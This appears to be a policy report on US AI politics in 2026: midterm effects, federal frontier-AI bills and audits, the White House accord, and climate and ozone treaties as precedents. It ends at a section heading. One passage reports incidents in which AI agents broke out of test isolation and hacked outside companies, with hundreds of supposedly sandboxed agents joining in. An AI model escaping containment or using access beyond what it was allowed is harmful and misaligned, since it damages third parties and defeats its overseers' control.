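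The strongest reply to Hashim is that AI may have influenced voters through other issues. Electricity prices are part of the cost of living, and technology executives' campaign spending is part of the argument about corruption. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, around four times as much as both AI networks combined. A voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill and resented Musk's spending might have told a pollster that the economy mattered most.

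The issue of AI probably affected some votes, and it could have been decisive in a close race. There is little evidence that it decided who controls Congress, because the Democratic lead was so wide that an issue that moved the vote by a point or two would have changed little beyond the size of the majority. Members who believe AI won them their seats will treat it as urgent, whether or not they are right. Republicans who believe they lost their seats over it may become more willing to support rules on AI.

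### Party alignment after the campaign

AI became a more clearly partisan issue during the campaign. Many Democrats ran against "tech titans", while the Republican president wanted data centers built faster. In Ohio, Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Many Democratic voters will have taken this as a cue from their party to distrust the industry.

Republicans are less united than that contrast suggests. As election day approached, many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction, and Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost his seat, also grew more sceptical of new data centres. Republican voters can dislike the industry as much as Democrats do. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reported that more than 75 per cent of Republicans and 69 per cent of Democrats in Connecticut, New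 York and New Jersey were concerned about misleading political material made with AI. But CBS News found that Republicans who opposed a local data centre still mostly voted Republican, so the party may lose few votes by ignoring them.

Democrats have yet to agree on how to turn opposition to the AI industry into law. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, describes their voters as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide under pressure to deliver results, because very different kinds of Democrats won. A progressive who wants to stop data centres and a moderate who wants the tax revenue from them could both campaign against Musk, but they will find it harder to write a bill together.

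Both networks continued to fund candidates from both parties, which slightly weakens the new party label. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, while Leading the Future gave nearly $600,000 to help Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who stresses American competitiveness. Members like these give each side people to negotiate with in the other party. They also let a well-funded opponent of regulation look in both parties for the 41 senators who could block a bill.

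## The search for a federal AI law, 2026

Throughout 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and their leaders wanted a national AI law to override state rules. Small groups of Republicans and Democrats were also drafting bills to impose binding duties on frontier developers. By early December Congress had passed neither kind.

### The White House framework of March 2026

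In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It called on Congress to protect children, prevent electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about the technology, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), whose list does not include testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

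Democrats did not object to protecting children or holding down electricity bills, but they opposed the framework because it would have displaced state laws while requiring little of developers. The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their own proposals with the framework, but would find it hard to do so and still satisfy their voters.

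Republicans were still divided over preemption. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that House leaders such as Steve Scalise supported broad bans on state AI rules, while colleagues concerned about states' rights opposed them. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Texas, Florida and Utah held companies to account.

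The White House had already clashed with a Republican state representative in Utah, Doug Fiefia, who proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition evidently didn't stop him from winning, though one state primary is weak evidence of what Republican voters think of AI.

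Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had blocked the 2025 moratorium, accepted preemption in principle but wanted more in return. Her draft would create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would also give developers a legal duty of care, require safeguards for children who use chatbots, and phase out online platforms' protection under Section 230, terms that few technology companies would consider minimally burdensome.

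### Members' positions by party

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, tried to find out where every member of Congress stood on AI. She used public statements and bills to sort members into three groups. She usually classed members as critical if they had sponsored stronger safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, and usually as positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. She classed those in between as mixed. She emailed all the members to ask whether they agreed, interviewed ten, received statements from 38 more, and changed some of her classifications.

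She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members, including three independents, though her party totals add up to 255. The figures for mixed members below are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.

| Attitude to AI | 134 Democrats | 118 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Generally critical | Nearly 60% | Less than 15% |
| Generally positive | Less than 15% | Nearly 70% |
| Mixed | More than 25% | More than 15% |

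Mathur admits that her method was subjective. More than half of Congress is missing from her data, and members who talk about AI probably hold stronger views than those who don't. The categories also combine separate questions. An article by Senator Mike Lee in favour of faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as evidence that he was positive about AI, but a senator can want both new power lines and compulsory safety tests.

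Replies from members' offices also changed the results. Mathur had originally classified a dozen more Democrats as critical, but reclassified them after their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Twelve members are about 9 per cent of the Democrats she sorted, so her first count would have been nearly 70 per cent critical. Some of the twelve may have had more nuanced views than their public statements suggested, and others may have been thinking about donors. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive rather than mixed.

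These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of about 45 points. Some members attributed the division to Republicans following Trump's lead. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a Republican who opposed more regulation, called the president's leadership "critical". Two members' accounts cannot establish what caused the split.

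The survey measured attitudes to AI, which do not reliably predict votes on a particular bill. A Republican who likes AI may still want an auditor to inspect the companies building it, and several Republicans sponsored or cosponsored bills that would require such inspections.

### The cross-party bills

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were still working together. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill is narrower than their original framework but more demanding than anything the White House had proposed.

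They also sponsored the GUARD Act, a bill on companion chatbots. In an NPR report carried by WYSO, Cochrane said it would restrict them for children and create criminal liability for making sexually explicit chatbots. Like the Take It Down Act, the bill addresses a narrow harm and would not settle how to govern frontier models.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House task force, worked on a broader law with the Democrat Lori Trahan. They published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They wrote that AI policy could last only "if it’s written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

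The draft included a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop AI models. Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia was among 203 state legislators from 42 states who warned that technology companies would use the ban to challenge state laws in court.

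Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, the Democrat Scott Peters, said that he had supported the June draft so that Congress "could develop a better bill", and that advice from researchers and civil society had produced one (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

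The stated purpose of *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold President Biden's cancelled order used. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying. An independent auditor would examine the developer every year, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

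Companies would have to publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and the role of outside organisations. They could redact sensitive details but would have to give the government a complete copy. They would also have to report safety incidents. These duties go well beyond Biden's reporting rule, mainly because an outsider would check companies' claims about themselves.

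A cabinet secretary would also have emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The same section would prevent any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on those grounds, which would give developers some protection against improvised orders from elsewhere in government.

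The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. So Illinois could probably keep regulating AI in hiring, but other states could not copy California's law on frontier developers. The clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which had threatened laws in many Republican states.

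Leaders of both parties showed little interest. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

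Before the summer, members of Congress who wanted rules for frontier AI mostly had to argue from forecasts, but now they could cite cases of AI agents breaking into companies' systems. The Democrat Sara Jacobs complained that AI companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other businesses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

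The companies' own warnings added to the pressure. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had to slow enough for safety work to keep up. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic supported letting independent watchdogs assess how the companies develop models. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

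The two party leaders in the House responded differently. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, agreed that AI was a serious issue but thought companies should regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said. He ruled out a halt to AI development because the United States would lose its lead over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading AI figures were saying about the need to slow down.

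One problem with Johnson's position is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not. This is the assurance game from the first section, played by companies rather than countries. A law could reassure each developer that its American rivals had to slow down too. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so Johnson's worry about China remains even if he is wrong about self-regulation.

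Some responses crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, a Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of Congress, spoke separately at the same Washington event, and both called for restrictions on AI. But Bannon had no vote in Congress, and most members left town that week to campaign. NPR judged that Democrats were ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

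### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI at the White House with the leaders of six companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called for "self-policing", and AP describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, although it left room for later regulation.

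By then, the president and supporters of the FRONTIER Act both favoured outside audits, but whether to make them compulsory remained in dispute. The president had welcomed audits as a voluntary measure, while the Act would require them. A company that refused an audit under the Act would break the law, but ignoring the accord is legal.

The accord could have helped either side of that dispute. Companies that get used to auditors have less reason to fight a law requiring audits, and Congress could learn from the audit results. But members who want to avoid a vote can cite the accord as proof that the industry is already handling the matter. By early December, it was still unclear which effect was stronger.

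### Plans for the Congress of 2027

The election changed the FRONTIER Act within weeks. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that turned the preemption clause into a floor, so states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

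On the same day, Jacobs and another Democrat, Don Beyer, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act with the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy liked that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a Republican, particularly one from a state where the White House had just helped kill a local bill, can accept minimum federal standards.

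Anthropic had meanwhile given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts reports in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, and the Commerce Department would still have to persuade a federal judge.

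| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors, voluntarily | None in law | Unaffected |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual independent audits | Emergency order from a cabinet secretary | July: no new state duties in three areas. November: stricter state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside review of companies' work | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | Stricter state laws survive |
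| Anthropic's draft | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The proposals have much in common on audits but differ most over state laws. On 30 November, Amodei went further than his company's draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he suggested letting the government block models that fail safety tests. He also raised the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

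Some Democrats wanted to go further. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, renew it every ten years, and give unions a seat on their boards (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published more conventional principles, including enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. It's hard to see how one bill could satisfy Jayapal and attract four Republican senators.

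Senate Democrats also disagreed about who should write the bill. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea during the contest for Democratic leader. In his letter of 19 November to the two candidates, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", a partisan argument that was unlikely to help recruit Republicans.

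Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, promised to advance bipartisan AI bills and create a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Schumer won another term as leader on 1 December by 38 votes to 12 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats*) and will be majority leader from January. He had not taken a public position on the committee, though his spokeswoman promised comprehensive AI legislation.

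Existing committees have little reason to give up authority over AI, whichever party leads them. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, the Democrat due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Sanders, who expects to chair another committee, did not endorse the idea either. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority.

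### Party division and the other obstacles

Party division does not fully explain why Republicans failed to pass the light-touch law they wanted. The House needs only a simple majority, and Republicans had passed a moratorium there in 2025 without Democratic votes. Yet by mid-September 2026 they had brought none of the summer's AI bills to the floor. Disagreements among themselves over state laws are the likelier reason. However, any such bill would also have needed at least seven Democratic senators to overcome the filibuster, and House leaders may have seen little point in a divisive vote on a bill that the Senate would block.

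The parties' differences mattered more for a safety law. The speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. Cross-party sponsors could not make him schedule their bill. Jeffries is due to become speaker in January, which should remove this obstacle in the House.

Preemption may have held the FRONTIER Act's sponsors together. In July three Republicans supported federal duties in a bill that also limited state laws. After the election Trahan had less need to offer that limit, and Obernolte held back from the version without it. Trahan changed the reporting and auditing duties at the same time, so his reasons are uncertain. Maloy's support for a floor suggests the disagreement is negotiable, but she is only one representative, and a bill would also need the support of four senators.

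The effect of the industry's lobbying is harder to assess. Using its own assumptions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The group has persuaded few people with this estimate. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the group asked him to veto it. But lobbyists can also succeed by keeping a bill from reaching a vote. Companies also want different things, and Anthropic's draft would give its competitors new duties as well as fewer state laws to follow.

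Rivalry between committees has probably caused delays more than lost votes. House committees approved 11 bills in one summer without a special panel. A dispute over jurisdiction could still take up several months of a two-year Congress whose second year is dominated by a presidential campaign.

Waiting for a better majority has given Democrats a bill closer to what they want, but has done much less to improve its chances of becoming law, because Trump can still veto it and has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, since they hold at least 259 House seats, up to 31 House Republicans.

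The NOTUS survey gives a rough idea of how many Republicans might support a safety law. At the upper limit of Mathur's estimate, 15 per cent of Republicans in the new Congress would be critical of AI, or about 26 in the House and six in the Senate. Six senators would be enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto. Members with mixed views might also vote for a bill, and some critical ones might not. Still, the calculation suggests that a safety law will need the president's signature, or at least his reluctance to veto a larger bill that contains it.

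The Senate cleared the 60-vote threshold on a related subject on 9 November, when it voted 73–25 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes protections against higher electricity bills from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That bill addresses a cost voters can see and does not require developers to test anything. National Law Review expects children's online safety and chip export controls to have the best chances in 2027, and suggests attaching AI measures to spending or defence bills that Trump would find harder to reject.

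Cruz is the Republican to watch on frontier AI. He led the Senate campaign for the moratorium in 2025, but in November he said bipartisan talks were already under way and that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He will probably want limits on state laws in exchange, but Trahan and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have just promised to leave stricter state laws in place.

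## Climate change and the ozone layer as precedents

The case for expecting a federal AI law in 2027 depends partly on Republicans and Democrats still agreeing about catastrophic risk. In the 1980s they agreed about two environmental risks: climate change and damage to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Their agreement on climate change collapsed, but their agreement on ozone lasted long enough to produce a treaty that the Senate approved unanimously.

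### Climate votes and opinion since 1988

Climate policy was still bipartisan in the Reagan years, according to *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect", according to E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*. Al Gore, a Democrat, had already led House hearings on the subject.

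Bush also called for action on acid rain in the same campaign, but the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that he would not say how fast he would act or who would pay. Congress still passed acid rain limits in 1990, with large majorities from both parties.

On climate, the consensus got as far as a treaty without binding limits. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention in October 1992, and Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*, pointed out that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it. Later votes were on measures with costs attached:

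| Year | Measure | Result | Members who broke with their party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | McCain–Lieberman bill: cap emissions at their 2000 level by 2010 | Failed in the Senate, 43–55 | 6 Republicans for, 10 Democrats against |
| 2009 | House climate bill: cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 | Passed the House, 219–212; no Senate vote | 8 Republicans for, 44 Democrats against |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act: subsidies for clean energy | Became law | No Republicans for, no Democrats against |
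| 2025 | One Big Beautiful Bill Act: ended many of those subsidies early | Became law | No Democrats for, 5 Republicans against |

Voters divided over the environment later than politicians. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. She combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18. Other things being equal, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. She notes that votes in Congress on the environment had always split along party lines.

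The partisan gap has kept growing. In 2001, 72 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. By March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 per cent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew survey from the same month in which 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little.

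Even so, 54 per cent of Republicans in that survey wanted the United States to take part in international climate efforts, although their party's president had just withdrawn it from the Paris climate agreement. Barack Obama joined the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. This history shows that, on a polarised issue, US participation in an executive agreement can end when the presidency changes party.

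### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

The most damaging vote for international climate policy came while both major US parties still agreed. In 1995, the members of the UN climate convention adopted the Berlin Mandate, a plan to negotiate stronger emissions limits for industrialised countries, with no new commitments for developing countries in that round. The talks were due to end in Kyoto in December 1997.

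That July the Senate voted on a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The text, U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed signing any climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

- **Developing countries.** If industrialised countries had to limit or reduce emissions, developing countries also had to accept "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period.
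- **Cost.** The agreement must not seriously harm the US economy.

The resolution passed 95–0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). It was non-binding, as the Republican politician Jack Kemp acknowledged in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. But President Bill Clinton needed the Senate's consent to ratify any treaty, so he could hardly ignore 95 of its members.

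China or India could have met the resolution's first test by promising to slow the growth of their emissions, without making equal cuts. But the Berlin Mandate, which the United States had accepted, ruled out even that promise, so no agreement could satisfy both the mandate and the resolution. The State Department wanted to raise the issue after Kyoto, which would have been too late for the Senate.

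The resolution did not win Clinton better terms. Developing countries refused to accept emission limits, and the Kyoto Protocol set them only for industrialised countries. Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Both the senators and the developing countries had a reasonable point. The resolution's preamble predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the industrialised world as early as 2015, and a treaty that leaves out the fastest-growing emitters can have only a limited effect on global emissions. But richer countries had produced most of the past emissions and still emitted far more per person.

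As with the 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium, senators agreed on what to reject, which hid their disagreement about what to do instead. The 65 sponsors included Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican who later mocked Gore over climate change. Senators who wanted a stronger treaty that included China could vote yes alongside those who wanted no treaty at all. The second test helped those who wanted no treaty, because the resolution never defined "serious harm".

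### Explanations for the climate divide

McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, emphasise organised opposition to climate science. In their account, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks began attacking the science in the early 1990s. Republican leaders joined in after winning Congress in 1994, and journalists who wanted to present both sides gave a few dissenting scientists more attention than their evidence deserved. Voters then followed the leaders and news outlets they already trusted.

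In ten years of Gallup polls, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether global warming had already begun grew from 11 points in 2001 to 41 in 2010. Republicans account for about two-thirds of the change, falling from 49 to 29 per cent, while Democrats rose from 60 to 70. The polls do not measure how much of this division was caused by the fossil fuel industry's campaign against climate science, which had already been running for about a decade by 2001, before most of the growth in the gap.

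In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2020) put more of the blame on cues from the other party, arguing that Republicans became sceptical partly because they kept hearing about climate change from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism over time and used software to analyse news coverage for possible causes. Cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, makes a similar argument and adds that even mainstream conservative outlets carried a more mixed message than the usual story of climate denial suggests.

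Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass expensive climate laws, so Republicans might have been reacting to the laws rather than to what Democrats said. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which provides better evidence of causation. But they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users are not a representative sample, and reading something once in a survey is very different from hearing it for ten years.

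Other evidence also suggests that cues from political elites shape views on climate change. McCright and Dunlap found that Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely than other Republicans to think it had begun (37 per cent against 44), while Democrats who said so were more likely than other Democrats to think it had (79 against 62). People who follow politics closely hear more cues, although they may also already be stronger partisans. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, exposure to news should not matter so much more for one subject than for the other.

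A third explanation is that bills made the cost of the remedies clear. This fits Congress well, since the 44 House Democrats who opposed their party's bill in 2009 are unlikely to have been following Republican cues. It fits public opinion less well, because the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42 per cent in 2008 to 32 per cent in 2009, and Gallup normally conducts this poll in March, three months before the House voted. Obama had just taken office, and a severe recession had begun. A bill's cost is also no evidence about whether the planet is warming, although people may be readier to doubt a problem when they dislike the solution.

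These explanations are compatible. Industry money may have turned Republican leaders against climate policy, after which cues from both parties' leaders divided voters. But the explanations suggest different tactics. Advocates who blame organised opposition will want to expose and outspend it, while those who blame Democratic cues will want fewer speeches on climate from Democrats and more from Republicans.

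### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, which would expose people to more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

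Ronald Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Declassified records posted by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, show that he overruled objections within his Cabinet. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in March 1988.

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that the Kyoto Protocol lacked. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Substitutes already existed for many spray cans. Substitutes for refrigeration were still in development in 1987, and the treaty helped create the market that made them worth finishing. Drivers and homeowners had to change very little.

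The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers, whereas one that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol could keep trading as before and benefit from everyone else's cuts.

The Montreal Protocol would probably have failed the Byrd–Hagel test, because it let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years. Senators accepted this in 1988. Developing countries used few CFCs at the time and had agreed to a delay rather than a full exemption, so American companies had much less to fear.

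Some Republican support for the Montreal Protocol outlasted the partisan split over climate. In 2022 the Senate voted 69–27 for the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Twenty-one Republicans voted for what was in effect a climate treaty, a month after every Republican in Congress who voted on the Inflation Reduction Act had opposed that bill. American manufacturers lobbied for the amendment because they wanted to sell the next generation of coolants, which suggests that the industry's interests mattered more to these senators than whether the subject was climate change.

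### How far AI resembles either case

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A few chemical companies | Most businesses and households | A few developers, for now |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | Partial, and expensive in 1997 | No obvious equivalent to a model that a law forbids |
| Military value | Little | Mostly indirect, through fuel | High |
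| Pace of change | Years | Decades | Months |

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in how few companies are involved. A rule on testing models would directly bind perhaps a dozen developers and would not raise petrol prices, as climate policy can. But while DuPont could replace one coolant with another, a developer that had to give up building superintelligence would have nothing comparable to sell, and its investors have invested in the expectation that it will succeed. Because the industry is so concentrated, a few companies and their backers can also fund super PACs on the scale seen in 2026.

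A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on CFC trade by joining the treaty. Restrictions on advanced chips could work the same way, since very few companies can make them, but only if joining an AI agreement gave a country access to the chips. US export controls are instead meant to keep China behind, and China can't get them lifted by accepting safety rules.

The ozone comparison probably fails most badly on military value. Military leaders did not think that giving up CFCs would lose them a war, but a government that restrains frontier AI may be giving up an advantage in hacking, intelligence or weapons. It therefore needs much more confidence that its rivals are doing the same.

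In domestic politics, AI in 2026 looks much as climate change did in the 1990s. Members of Congress are already divided, judging by the NOTUS survey, but in mid-2025 voters in the two parties were equally concerned. If AI follows the same path, voters will divide as they learn where their leaders stand, probably faster than they did over climate, because politicians get something new to argue about every few weeks. However, one precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and AI still has prominent Republican critics, such as Josh Hawley, while many voters are only starting to pay attention.

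Data centres could speed up the division by making AI an environmental issue. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44 per cent who worried that much about climate change (UPI, 2026). More than half of Democrats felt this way. No environmental problem in the poll worried more than 38 per cent of Republicans a great deal, yet about half of Republicans opposed a local data centre in the August survey. The questions differ, but campaigners who want Republican votes would probably do better to talk about electricity bills and local control than about emissions.

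Judging by the Byrd–Hagel vote, the Senate would be very unlikely to accept an AI treaty that limited American developers but exempted Chinese ones. An AI agreement would have little point without China anyway, so negotiators are less likely to repeat Kyoto's exemption. Timing could be harder to agree on, because while Montreal's ten-year delay for developing countries was tolerable for refrigerators, in AI even a one-year delay for the country that is behind could be long enough for it to take the lead.

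## AI summits and the United Nations, 2023–2026

No global treaty restricts frontier AI the way the Montreal Protocol restricts ozone-depleting chemicals. Since 2023, governments have issued declarations at four AI summits and created two bodies at the United Nations, but none of these requires a country to restrict or even test a model. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024. That treaty binds countries that ratify it, but exempts national security work and gives them some choice in how they apply it to private companies.

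The list of countries endorsing the main summit texts changed each time:

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
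| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley and Seoul

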